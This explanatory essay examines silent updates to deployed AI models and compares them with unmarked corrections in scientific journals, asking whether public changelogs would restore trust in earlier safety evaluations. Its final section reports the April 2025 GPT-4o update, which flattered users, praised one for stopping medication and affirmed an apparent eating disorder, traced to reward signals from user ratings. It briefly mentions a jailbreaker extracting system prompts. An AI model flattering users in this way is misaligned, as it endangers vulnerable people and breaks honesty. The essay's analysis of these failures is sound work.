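# Silent updates to deployed AI models: would a public changelog restore trust in earlier safety evaluations?

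## What a model name refers to and what can change behind it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek run AI models on their own computers and let other people use them over the internet. People choose a model by name, either from a menu in an app such as ChatGPT or in a request to the company's API, the interface through which one program calls another. Developers and outside groups test these models for dangerous behaviour and publish the results under the same names. Someone who reads that a model refused 97 percent of dangerous requests in a test will naturally assume that the result applies to whatever model the company now offers under that name.

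Developers keep changing their models after release, often without changing the name. A *silent update* is a change to a deployed AI system that could affect its behaviour and that the developer makes without public notice or a new name or version. Some scientific journals similarly alter published papers without a correction note, and the researchers who documented this practice have proposed that publishers log every change in public. AI developers could do the same with a *changelog*, a dated public list of changes to a product, and several already keep some form of one. Whether requiring developers to keep a full changelog would restore trust in earlier safety tests depends first on what a model name refers to.

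### From a request to an answer

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the request first goes to a router, software controlled by the provider that decides which model will handle it. The router can follow a fixed rule. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), requests for "gpt-5.6" have gone to a model whose full name is gpt-5.6-sol since July 2026. The choice can also depend on the question. Anthropic built filters into Claude Fable 5 that look for cybersecurity work, and when they detect it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, even though the request still names Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, describes evaluators who saw this switch happen in the middle of tasks. It was recorded in a separate log event rather than in the response.

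Next, the software puts a *system prompt* in front of the user's words. It contains standing instructions about how the model should behave, and users normally don't see it. The model's developer writes the system prompt for its own app, while a business that builds a product on the API writes its own and can change it at any time. The model's name stays the same, though the wording affects safety. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's published report on the model's safety tests and safeguards), Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt. Anthropic saw the same effect with a later model.

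The text then passes through the model itself, which consists of its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. If only the developer runs a model, only the developer can change its weights. But when a model is openly released, another company hosting it may serve a compressed or modified copy under the original name, as the computer security researchers Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Developers also replace weights without changing the name. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), on 31 July 2026 the company put a retrained model of the same size and architecture behind the API name deepseek-v4-flash, and customers did not have to change their requests.

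A model's *reasoning settings* control how long it works on a problem before answering. Developers who use the API can usually choose a level, and everyone else gets the provider's default. OpenAI set the default to medium for GPT-5, no reasoning for GPT-5.1, and medium again for GPT-5.5. Those changes came with new model names, but a name doesn't show which setting produced a particular answer. DeepSeek ran its published coding tests of V4 Flash at the maximum level, but it recommends the low level to customers for simple tasks.

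*Safety filters* are components beside or inside the model that detect certain requests or answers and block, redirect or alter them. OpenAI runs classifiers in addition to the refusals it trains into the weights, and it applies stricter treatment to accounts it considers higher-risk, so two people using the same model name on the same day can face different thresholds. Since November 2026, developers using DeepSeek's API have been able to turn on an optional safety check of inputs and outputs. Occasionally the model name indicates which filters apply. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, the first for general use with extra safeguards and the second for a small number of trusted partners with some of those safeguards lifted.

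A provider can also change the serving software, the code that runs the model on its hardware. These changes can be harmless. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for API customers and stated that the weights were the same. Other changes can affect evaluation results. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded how both models understood pictures. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had tested GPT-6 Sol on harmful images on 23 September may have partly measured the bug.

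The *served configuration* is everything that produces an answer at a given moment: weights, system prompt, filters, settings, routing and software together.

### Aliases and snapshots

Providers offer two kinds of model name. An *alias* is a name that the provider may point at a different version at any time. A *snapshot* is a name, usually dated, that the provider says will keep pointing at one version, for customers who want something fixed to build on.

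OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias for whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI repointed it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Its documentation page, *chat-latest*, lists no dated snapshot that a tester could keep using. When OpenAI moved the undated names of some audio models to newer versions in January, it did give the dated names of the old versions for anyone who still needed them. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind a "latest" name. It says only that its stable names "usually don't change".

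A model's name doesn't reliably show whether its weights are fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is a snapshot with fixed weights. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing snapshot. But the same document says that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word) can change over time, and that this occasionally makes a small difference to behaviour. The "configuration" in the promise therefore covers much less than the configuration used to serve the model, so even if Anthropic keeps the promise, a snapshot mainly fixes the weights.

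DeepSeek mostly uses aliases and logs the changes. Between May 2024 and April 2026, the name deepseek-chat pointed to eleven successive versions, each with an entry in the change log. Customers took another name, deepseek-v4-pro, to mean a particular model, V4 Pro, which was the company's top model. But in its launch notice for V4.1 Flash, a smaller and newer model, DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September 2026 it would send all requests for deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash, at the lower Flash price, until a V4.1 Pro came out. In an email to its API customers, which a forum user posted (lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*), DeepSeek justified the switch by saying that Flash had surpassed Pro on all key metrics.

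The switch never took place as announced. According to IT Home's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), DeepSeek announced the plan on 9 September, postponed the switch on 10 September to the 14th, and said on 11 September that it would keep V4 Pro running, citing user demand. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) quoted the change log entry for 10 September on the day it appeared, when it still included the rerouting. The entry now contains the decision to keep V4 Pro, but it is still dated 10 September and has no note that DeepSeek rewrote it. In a journal this would count as a stealth correction. In early November the launch notice still announced the rerouting. A reader who had tested V4 Pro in late August and saw only that notice would wrongly conclude that the results had lapsed.

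On 10 September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and began sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture. The name has now referred to at least three models since April: a preview, a retrained version in July, and the September replacement. DeepSeek reported that the July version scored 76.7 on CyberGym, a test of how well a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, and that its replacement scored 88.1. That difference is relevant to anyone worried about hacking. DeepSeek logged each change, so these were not silent updates. But the log entries consist mostly of capability scores, and none of them includes how often the new version refuses harmful requests.

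### What a safety evaluation tests

A *safety evaluation* runs a configuration of a model on a set of prompts or tasks and scores the outputs. The score might be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, or the number of jailbreak attempts it withstands. Readers can easily overlook which configuration the testers used, and it is often not the one users get.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains claims about at least two configurations under one model name. One set of tests measures how often the model's responses stay within OpenAI's policies in difficult conversations like those that came up in real use. OpenAI ran these tests "without system-level safeguards" to check the behaviour of the model itself. It did the same when testing jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's training to refuse, and it notes that the results measure only one layer of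 its defences. But it ran the tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place.

Testing a model without filters is useful because filters fail, and the tests show how the model behaves without them. But it also means that different changes undermine different claims. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training for the improvement. If OpenAI loosened a classifier, the 91.5 percent figure would still be correct for the weights, but the product would be less safe. If it retrained the weights and left the filters unchanged, the figure would describe a model that nobody could use any more.

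An evaluation result can also depend on filters and routing. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because Fable 5's filters route these tasks to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic weakened the filters, the result would no longer hold, even if the weights stayed the same.

OpenAI states in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch. So "GPT-5.6 Sol" in the September card may not be exactly the same model as the GPT-5.6 Sol launched in July. The card opens with a change log, but the log covers changes to the document, such as health scores that OpenAI revised after finding a misconfigured test. A reader can't use it to find out whether the Astra on sale in December is the one that OpenAI tested for the card.

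### Stable references and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis define *resolution* as a mapping r from names to configurations. If i is a name, r(i) is the configuration that someone reaches by using it, and r(i) = ⊥ means that the name doesn't lead to any configuration. The result can vary with the circumstances, so they also write r(i; c), where c is a single observation (a particular time, user, region or type of account). A *context* C is all the observations that matter for some purpose, such as every European customer during 2026.

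The reference is *stable* over C if r(i; c) is the same configuration for every c in C. A safety claim about the system named i, meant for use in C, is *bound* if i refers to a configuration and the reference is stable over C. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*. A reference that is stable over a narrow C may not be stable over a wider one. For example, a chatbot's name might be a stable reference for one afternoon in one country, but not over a month or across two countries on the same afternoon.

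These definitions raise two difficulties. Read literally, "the same configuration" means that swapping a single server would break the reference. Ristea and Mavroudis soften this by saying that a reference fails when the name leads to *materially* different configurations, but they do not say how to tell which differences are material, and any rule about logging changes will have to define this. The second difficulty is that a reference could be stable without anyone outside the company being able to know it. Under the literal definition, a claim resting on that reference would be bound, but in their explanation Ristea and Mavroudis also require that a later party can reliably recover the configuration. This stricter reading is the useful one: a claim is bound if later readers can establish which served configuration it was about.

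On that reading, a name that moves between models can still identify one of them if it comes with a date. The name deepseek-v4-flash has referred to several models, but "deepseek-v4-flash on 5 August 2026" refers to one set of weights, and a reader can work out which from DeepSeek's change log. To identify the whole served configuration, the log would also have to cover prompts, filters and software, and record where users get different treatment at the same time. Outsiders currently have little else to go on. Ristea and Mavroudis found that the identifier OpenAI returned for its serving setup kept changing even under dated snapshot names.

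This invented example shows what goes wrong without a public record of model updates. On 3 March a university group sends 1,000 requests for help with poisons to a model called Heron 2, which refuses 970 of them, and the group publishes the result. On 20 March the developer retrains Heron 2 to reduce needless refusals, keeps the name and tells nobody. The new version would refuse 820 of the same requests. In May a hospital reads the study and gives its staff access to Heron 2.

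The study is accurate. Heron 2, as it was on 3 March, did refuse 970 requests, and no later event can make that false. Ristea and Mavroudis would split the claim into a substantive part, that some configuration had this property, and a referential part, that people who use the name now reach that configuration. The first part holds and the second has failed. From the study alone the hospital learns nothing dependable about the system its staff are using. (Successive versions do tend to resemble each other, so the old figure is a hint, but how good a hint depends on the size of a change that the hospital has never heard of.)

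Suppose the hospital repeats the test and counts 820 refusals. It still can't tell whether the university group made a mistake, its own test differed in some detail, or the model changed. tairc, in *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, describes a public agency in this position, with one result on Friday, another on Monday, and no version record to help it choose among the explanations. Silent updates to some models weaken the evidence about all models, even those that haven't changed. If the developer had left Heron 2 alone, the hospital would be hardly better off on the day it read the study, because it would have no way to know that.

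The hospital could have concluded from a public log entry reading "20 March: new weights, fewer refusals" that the 970 figure came from an earlier system. Someone would still have had to rerun the test to get the 820 figure.

### Two senses of trust

Trusting a result can mean feeling confident in it or having good grounds to rely on it. In May the hospital still feels confident in the study, but because of the silent update, the hospital no longer has good grounds to rely on it.

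With V4 Pro, by contrast, DeepSeek gave notice, and people who had built on the model were uneasy. The AI Downside cites a developer of education software who said that each upgrade changes how closely a model follows safety instructions, so content safety has to be reviewed again. Yet V4 Pro stayed in service, and judging by the change log, a test of its weights from late August was as valid after 14 September as before.

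A changelog can therefore give people more evidence for judging an earlier safety evaluation while lowering their confidence in it. Someone who has read the list of eleven versions behind the name deepseek-chat will probably, and rightly, trust a 2024 safety test of deepseek-chat less than someone who hasn't.

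## Unmarked corrections in scientific journals and the proposed public log

A published paper, like an AI model, keeps its name for years while people cite it and build on it. When a journal corrects a paper, it normally attaches a notice explaining what changed and why, so people who relied on the earlier version can tell whether the correction affects them. The researchers who proposed a public log began collecting cases of missing notices after one of them noticed that a journal had silently changed a paper he had questioned.

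### A figure replaced without a note

In March 2024 René Aquarius, a neurosurgery researcher at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, was reading up for an animal study on brain haemorrhage. He noticed that a 2016 paper on the blood-brain barrier in *Neuroscience Letters* showed images that looked identical for different groups. He reported this on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, and one of the authors replied that they were checking the original data.

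A month later Aquarius went back to the paper and found a new figure in place of the old one. He commented on PubPeer that he could find "no erratum, corrigendum or a simple log-entry that something has been changed", as quoted in *‘Stealth corrections’*, an article on the news site Retraction Watch. He also informed Elsevier, the journal's publisher, and in July the journal issued a corrigendum, or correction notice.

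For about three months, two versions of the paper circulated under the same title and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. The new figure may have been accurate, but Aquarius objected that readers can't judge a paper without knowing what has happened to it. Readers who saw only the replacement had no reason to wonder how carefully the authors had handled the rest of their data, as someone who had seen the duplicated images reasonably might.

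### The 131 articles

On PubPeer, Aquarius found other researchers who had seen papers change in the same way, and several of them spent months collecting cases. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024) defines a stealth correction as one or more changes to a published scientific article, lasting or temporary, with no correction note or other indicator to alert readers. The definition covers changes of any size, whatever the motive. Because any indicator is enough to avoid the label, a visible version number might suffice.

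Nobody can search for these changes directly, because seeing one requires copies of the article from before and after the change. Aquarius and colleagues therefore started with cases they had come across themselves. They asked other "sleuths", people who look for errors and fraud in published papers alongside their day jobs, and went through sleuths' social media accounts. They also searched PubPeer for comments containing terms such as "no erratum", "no corrigendum" and "stealth". They found 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024.

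According to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?*, the articles came from ten publishers, and in 92 of them the content (figures, data or text) was changed. The other 39 changes were to author information (such as a deleted author or affiliation), additional information (such as ethics and conflict-of-interest statements), or the record of the editorial process (such as the editor's name or the publication date).

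A few of the content changes removed signs that authors had used AI. Some authors had accidentally pasted "Regenerate response", a ChatGPT button label, into their papers, and the phrase later disappeared from the published versions. Without it, readers lose evidence that would have led them to ask about AI use. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist and co-author of the study who builds tools to find suspicious phrases, told Retraction Watch that he wanted authors to be accountable for using such technology without disclosing it.

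A single journal, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*, accounts for 76 of the 131 articles and 76 of the 92 changes to content. In all 76, the journal had replaced an image after someone pointed out signs of duplication. Without that journal, the study has 55 articles and only 16 changes to content.

Much of what outsiders know about the journal comes from the same sleuths. For Better Science's *victims as perpetrators* (2021), a post on a combative blog about research fraud, describes how the replacements came to light. PubPeer users had pointed out that the same images appeared in supposedly unrelated cancer papers. The journal then uploaded new versions, sometimes within three days of the comments, and by January 2021 it had replaced figures in almost 60 papers. Its tables of contents did not mention the changes, but the sleuths could compare the new versions with many of the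 originals, which were still on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share papers. The new PDFs also had recent dates in their metadata.

According to the blog, the papers came from a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated studies. Teixeira da Silva (2024), in *Critical assessment of a cancer/oncology journal that suddenly ceased publication*, also considers a link to paper mills likely, and writes that the journal altered an unknown number of papers before it closed in December 2021. The journal's policy on handling problems after publication also appears to have changed between 2020 and 2021, but Teixeira da Silva could not establish exactly when.

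Aquarius says in Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles* that the papers in these 76 cases are still in PubMed, the main search system for medical research, where scientists can find them and use them in hypotheses and grant applications. The cases therefore matter even if they are the misconduct of one obscure journal.

Publishers acted on only a minority of the 131 papers. Physics World counts five papers that received an official correction, nine that received an expression of concern (a formal warning that a paper may be unreliable), 11 that were retracted, and 17 that went back to their original version. Some papers fall into more than one group, so at least 89 had none of these outcomes. Among the 17 reversals, some replacement figures in the Balkan journal stayed up for as long as 18 months before the originals were restored with their apparent faults,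 so readers saw different figures depending on when they looked.

Aquarius says that nobody knows how often publishers make silent changes, because they make them silently. The sample doesn't represent the rest of the literature, since it could include a change only if somebody already doubted the paper, had kept or found an old copy, and posted about it. Papers with duplicated images attract that attention, but a silently altered number in a table that nobody had questioned would almost certainly be missed. A publisher whose papers sleuths watch closely will also look worse than one they ignore. The study shows that stealth corrections happen at several publishers, including very large ones, but it can't support much more than that.

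### The 2026 update

In a February 2026 post, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues added 32 articles, for a total of 163. They used the same methods and warn that they have probably found only a small minority of cases. This time only eight of the changes were to content. Another 19 were to the record of the editorial process, all of them at MDPI, a large open-access publisher.

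In 16 of the MDPI cases, the publisher left the papers unchanged but moved them from a "special issue", a themed collection with its own editor, to an ordinary section of the journal. In every case the editor of the special issue was an author of the paper. The Directory of Open Access Journals, an index that many libraries and funders rely on, requires that such papers make up less than 25 percent of a special issue, and it can remove journals that break the rule. If a special issue has 20 papers and its editor co-authored six of them, the share is 30 percent. Moving two of the six elsewhere leaves four out of 18, or 22 percent, which complies.

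Aquarius and colleagues conclude that MDPI moved the papers to lower its percentages. They infer this from the pattern, though it's hard to think of an innocent reason why all 16 papers would have the special issue's editor as an author. These cases date from August 2024 or earlier. The researchers have found no recent ones and suggest a new correction process at MDPI may have ended the practice.

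In the other three MDPI cases, a peer reviewer's name changed to "anonymous" while the text of the review stayed the same. MDPI cited European privacy law. The change came after sleuths had linked the reviewer to a review mill, a group suspected of mass-producing peer reviews. The reviewer says on PubPeer that they did not write the review. Privacy may justify removing a name, but it doesn't explain why MDPI couldn't note the removal on the page.

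The three Elsevier cases are closer to the one that started the research. According to PubPeer reports from December 2024 to May 2025, an image in each paper changed without notice. All three papers were retracted 4 to 12 months after the sleuths noticed the change. Until then, the silent fix was arguably worse than no fix, because the papers were still unsound enough to retract but no longer had the visible fault that a careful reader could have spotted.

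The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes conference papers, altered the introductions to three volumes of proceedings without notifying readers. It removed references and, in one case, rewrote much of the text. It had published notices of concern stating that peer review for the conferences had been compromised and urging people not to cite the papers. It seems to have removed its own citations to those papers to follow that advice.

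### The proposed log

In both 2024 and 2026, Aquarius and colleagues made the same three recommendations:

1. All publishers should track all changes to the published record in an open, uniform and transparent way, preferably with online submission systems that "log every change publicly, making stealth corrections impossible".
2. There should be clear definitions and guidelines for all types of correction.
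3. The scientific community should remain vigilant and publicly register the stealth corrections it finds. (The researchers have since written a free guide to doing this.)

The first proposal is the most ambitious. At present, an editor who changes a paper also decides whether to announce the change. If the software wrote a public entry whenever someone altered a file, nobody would make that decision, and an embarrassed author or a busy production department could no longer skip the notice.

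A log can make stealth corrections impossible, though, only if nobody can change an article without the log recording it. Journals often manage manuscripts in one system and host the finished articles in another, so a log in the first would miss a PDF that someone swapped in the second. The publisher must also be unable to rewrite the log. DeepSeek's change log did not meet this second condition, because the company replaced its entry for 10 September with different news under the same date.

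Cabanac has suggested a blockchain to deal with rewriting. This is a ledger shared by many computers, so nobody can alter an old entry without others noticing. It would protect existing entries, but it couldn't create an entry for a change that bypassed the system or show whether the reason given for a change was the real one.

The recommendation also leaves open what an entry should contain. Aquarius, quoted in Radboud University's *Stealth corrections in scientific articles*, wants the date and the reason. That would be much better than silence, but an entry such as "14 April: Figure 3 replaced because of an error" doesn't let a reader see how bad the error was or check whether the new figure fits the old data. The publisher would also have to keep the earlier version available.

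### What publishers already have

Publishers already share a system for flagging corrections. It is called Crossmark and is run by Crossref, a nonprofit through which publishers register DOIs. Crossmark puts a button on an article's web page and in its PDF. When a publisher corrects or retracts the article, it registers the notice with Crossref. Anyone who then clicks the button can see that there is an update, even in a PDF they downloaded years ago. Crossref wants publishers to register an update when a change is likely to affect how people interpret or credit the work, but they can fix spelling and formatting without one.

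The Crossmark button can reach people who already have the old version of an article, which a log on the publisher's website would not. But it depends on what publishers register, so if a publisher replaces a figure and registers nothing, the button will still show the article as current.

Crossmark also doesn't cover journals without DOIs, such as the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*, which had the largest group of known stealth corrections. Even retractions, the most serious kind of notice, often fail to reach readers. Many retracted papers have no retraction mark on publishers' sites or on the services that collect papers from them, and unmarked copies stay in researchers' own files.

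Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review or without it, come closer to the proposed log. When authors upload a revised paper to arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, it numbers and timestamps the new version and keeps the old one online. The first study of stealth corrections was posted there, and its page lists version 1 with a timestamp of 10 September 2024 at 20:26:15 UTC, an entry that no editor had to approve. In Science Integrity Alliance's *Repositories as the Foundation for a Verifiable Research Ecosystem*, Shearer and Furcila include this kind of versioning among the ways that online repositories can strengthen research integrity.

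Authors on arXiv don't have to give a full account of what they changed, and they have less need to because readers can compare the two files. But someone working from a saved copy of version 1 gets no warning that version 2 exists. A journal could provide most of what Aquarius and colleagues want by combining a version history like arXiv's with alerts like Crossmark's. The technology is decades old, so the main obstacle is how much publishers are willing to disclose.

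### Which changes are too small to flag

Aquarius thinks that publishers should disclose every correction, even of a misplaced comma. MDPI told Retraction Watch that it broadly agreed with the study's sentiment and had introduced a "minor correction" category to announce non-scientific changes publicly. But it did not accept that removing a paper from a special issue was a stealth correction. In its view, such a move "does not impact the scientific record" and needs no public notice.

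Elsevier's spokesperson replied that the company does not correct articles without a formal notice, and that it would investigate the papers the researchers had identified. The three silently replaced images in the 2026 update are hard to reconcile with the first statement. Elsevier may well have the policy but fail to follow it consistently, which is a good argument for having software make the log entries.

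Julia Rohrer, a psychologist at Leipzig University, finds stealth corrections "very troubling", particularly when they remove figures, authors or traces of ChatGPT. But she's happy for journals to fix harmless mistakes quietly, as one had recently done after she left her middle initial off a paper. She argues that attention is limited, so journals need clear guidelines on which changes to flag, in addition to "transparently tracking all changes and a complete version history".

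Rohrer and Aquarius disagree less than it seems. Under her system, the missing initial would still appear in the version history, where anyone could find it, but it wouldn't trigger an alert. Readers who got a notice for every comma would soon ignore them all, including the important ones. Separating the log from the alerts lets the log be complete without making the alerts useless. MDPI's position on special issues is different because it would leave some changes with no public notice.

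Deciding which edits to flag is hard because changing a few words can alter a claim. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article described a *Nature* opinion piece whose title originally said that doing science is difficult in India today. According to the reader, *Nature* later narrowed the claim by changing "science" to "social science research", with no note on the page. For a while, PubMed still listed the piece under the old title.

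The MDPI cases show that a change can also be trivial for one purpose and important for another. A biologist who wants to use a paper's results has no reason to care whether it belongs to a special issue, but this matters to someone judging whether the paper had independent editorial review or whether the journal meets the directory's 25 percent rule. When a publisher decides that a change is too minor to record, it decides for all these readers, and in this case it had an interest in the decision. A complete log lets readers apply their own standards.

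Public notices can be misleading too. Tom Heyman, a methodology researcher at Leiden University, co-authored a 2020 study of correction notices in psychology journals. He told Retraction Watch that the silent changes to content often seemed "really impactful", while public notices regularly described changes as minor and said they didn't affect the conclusions. This contrast is probably due in part to how the sleuths found their cases, since few people would report a silently corrected typo. But Heyman adds that some changes announced as minor may affect the conclusions. He suggests asking peer reviewers to assess corrections, which journals don't usually do.

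Authors have a strong incentive to describe their corrections as minor. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance many journals follow, advises that a correction may be enough, and a retraction inappropriate, if the main results and conclusions are "not unduly affected". Eugenie Reich, a lawyer who represents scientific whistleblowers, criticised this test in a guest article for Retraction Watch, arguing that authors can use a corrected paper to win grants, whereas a retracted one is worthless for fundraising.

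Her example is a 2015 paper in *Nature Medicine*. The second of its two corrections revised several figures and stated that the revisions did not affect the conclusions. One of Reich's clients had challenged the data. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute later paid $15 million to settle a case about grant fraud, and conceded that the paper's senior author had been wrong to rely on it in grant applications. Both corrections were public, and a log would have recorded them, but anyone who took the second correction's description at face value would still have got the wrong idea.

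Reich wants journals to hold authors to their methods and data as originally published, and to retract a paper automatically if its authors can't stand by them. One commenter replied that most corrections don't change a paper's conclusions, and that automatic retraction would discourage authors from reporting their own mistakes. That prediction about authors seems right to me.

An author who expects a journal to retract a whole paper over one mislabelled figure has a strong reason not to report the error, or to ask the journal to correct it without a public notice.

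### The National Academies report

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government and the public on scientific questions, set up a committee on corrections and retractions. Its report, *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, came out on 24 November 2026. Randy Schekman, a cell biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, chaired the committee. Its 14 members included Dorothy Bishop, who hosted the 2026 update on stealth corrections on her blog.

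The committee's main complaint is that journals are too slow. *Corrections and Retractions*, the National Academies' summary of the report, sets out a timetable that starts when an editor learns of a concern. The journal should assess the concern within 4 weeks. By 12 weeks it should have published a final or interim notice, or be deciding what to do, and by 25 weeks it should have resolved most cases. COPE asks journals to respond promptly but gives no timetable, as 文 (2026) notes in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误*, a news report based on *Nature*'s coverage.

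Journals don't usually disclose when they first heard about a problem, so nobody knows how long they take to respond. The committee wants them to start disclosing that date. It would be useful in any log entry because it would show how long a publisher had left readers with a paper it had reason to doubt.

The recommendations that the Academies highlight don't include a public log of every change. The timetable would help with some stealth corrections, because a journal has to publish a notice to meet it and can't just silently replace a figure. But the timetable starts only when an editor becomes aware of a concern, so it would never apply to a change that nobody has complained about, such as moving a paper out of a special issue.

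The committee also wants to remove the stigma from corrections. Schekman said that authors face a huge psychological barrier when they correct honest mistakes, and Bishop said that they shouldn't associate retraction with misconduct. Stigma is a plausible reason for stealth corrections. If every paper had a public history and most histories contained a few entries, a single entry would look less like a confession, though researchers have had to test experimentally whether admitting errors raises or lowers trust. C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, called the timetable and the more active search for problems sensible and useful, but cautioned that some of the report's other appeals repeat norms that are often stated and hard to enforce.

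The report itself needed correcting. The Academies had planned to release it on 19 November but paused the release because some citations had the wrong first names for authors. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) apologises for the delay and explains that staff had checked all the citations earlier in the year, but then added references while revising the report in response to peer review, and nobody checked the citations again before the planned release. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed the report as "re-released after corrections".

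## GPT-4o in April 2025: new weights under an unchanged name

In April 2025, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. OpenAI published a three-sentence notice of the update, unlike the journals in the stealth corrections study, which changed papers without telling anyone. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI withdrew it within a week.

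### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out just after the rollback, and a longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

OpenAI started moving users to the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" to ChatGPT and got an encouraging reply.

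Other replies were more worrying. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) reports that one user posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of them for deciding to come off their medication. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes another user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT supplied one celebrating "the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI accepted that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

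Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, as quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

OpenAI didn't publish the system prompt it had used or the one that replaced it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the two using copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from the model. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This was the only change outsiders could see, and Willison at first took the old wording to be the cause of the model's sycophancy. OpenAI later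 confirmed that it wasn't, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

### How approval ratings got into the training

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can measure whether an answer is correct, safe or helpful, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends partly on how much each signal counts.

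The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

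A modest change in weighting could do this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If ratings count for 10 percent of the total, the flattering answer scores lower overall (0.9 × −0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.13). If they count for 40 percent, it scores higher (0.6 × −0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.08), and training will favour flattery.

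OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or any experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Its explanation is plausible, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached a similar one, but outsiders can't verify it.

### The missing test

The new version did well on the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch it. Its scores on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small number of people the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions on topics such as suicide and health.

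None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees told them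 that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI still chose HH because users in the A/B test had been more likely to come back to it every day.

If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific worry about the model on the day it announced the update.

### What the release note told readers

In the 25 April entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI describes "additional improvements to GPT-4o" that made the model better at choosing when to save memories and at solving problems in science and mathematics. OpenAI also reports "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made it "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". In the third sentence, OpenAI says it hopes users will agree.

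OpenAI may have posted the entry a little after it released the model. On the 25th, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI hadn't yet shared an official change log. After the weekend, the news site BGR quoted the entry and complained about its lack of detail. The entry still has the wording BGR quoted, so OpenAI at least didn't rewrite it after the embarrassment, whereas DeepSeek did rewrite its entry on V4 Pro.

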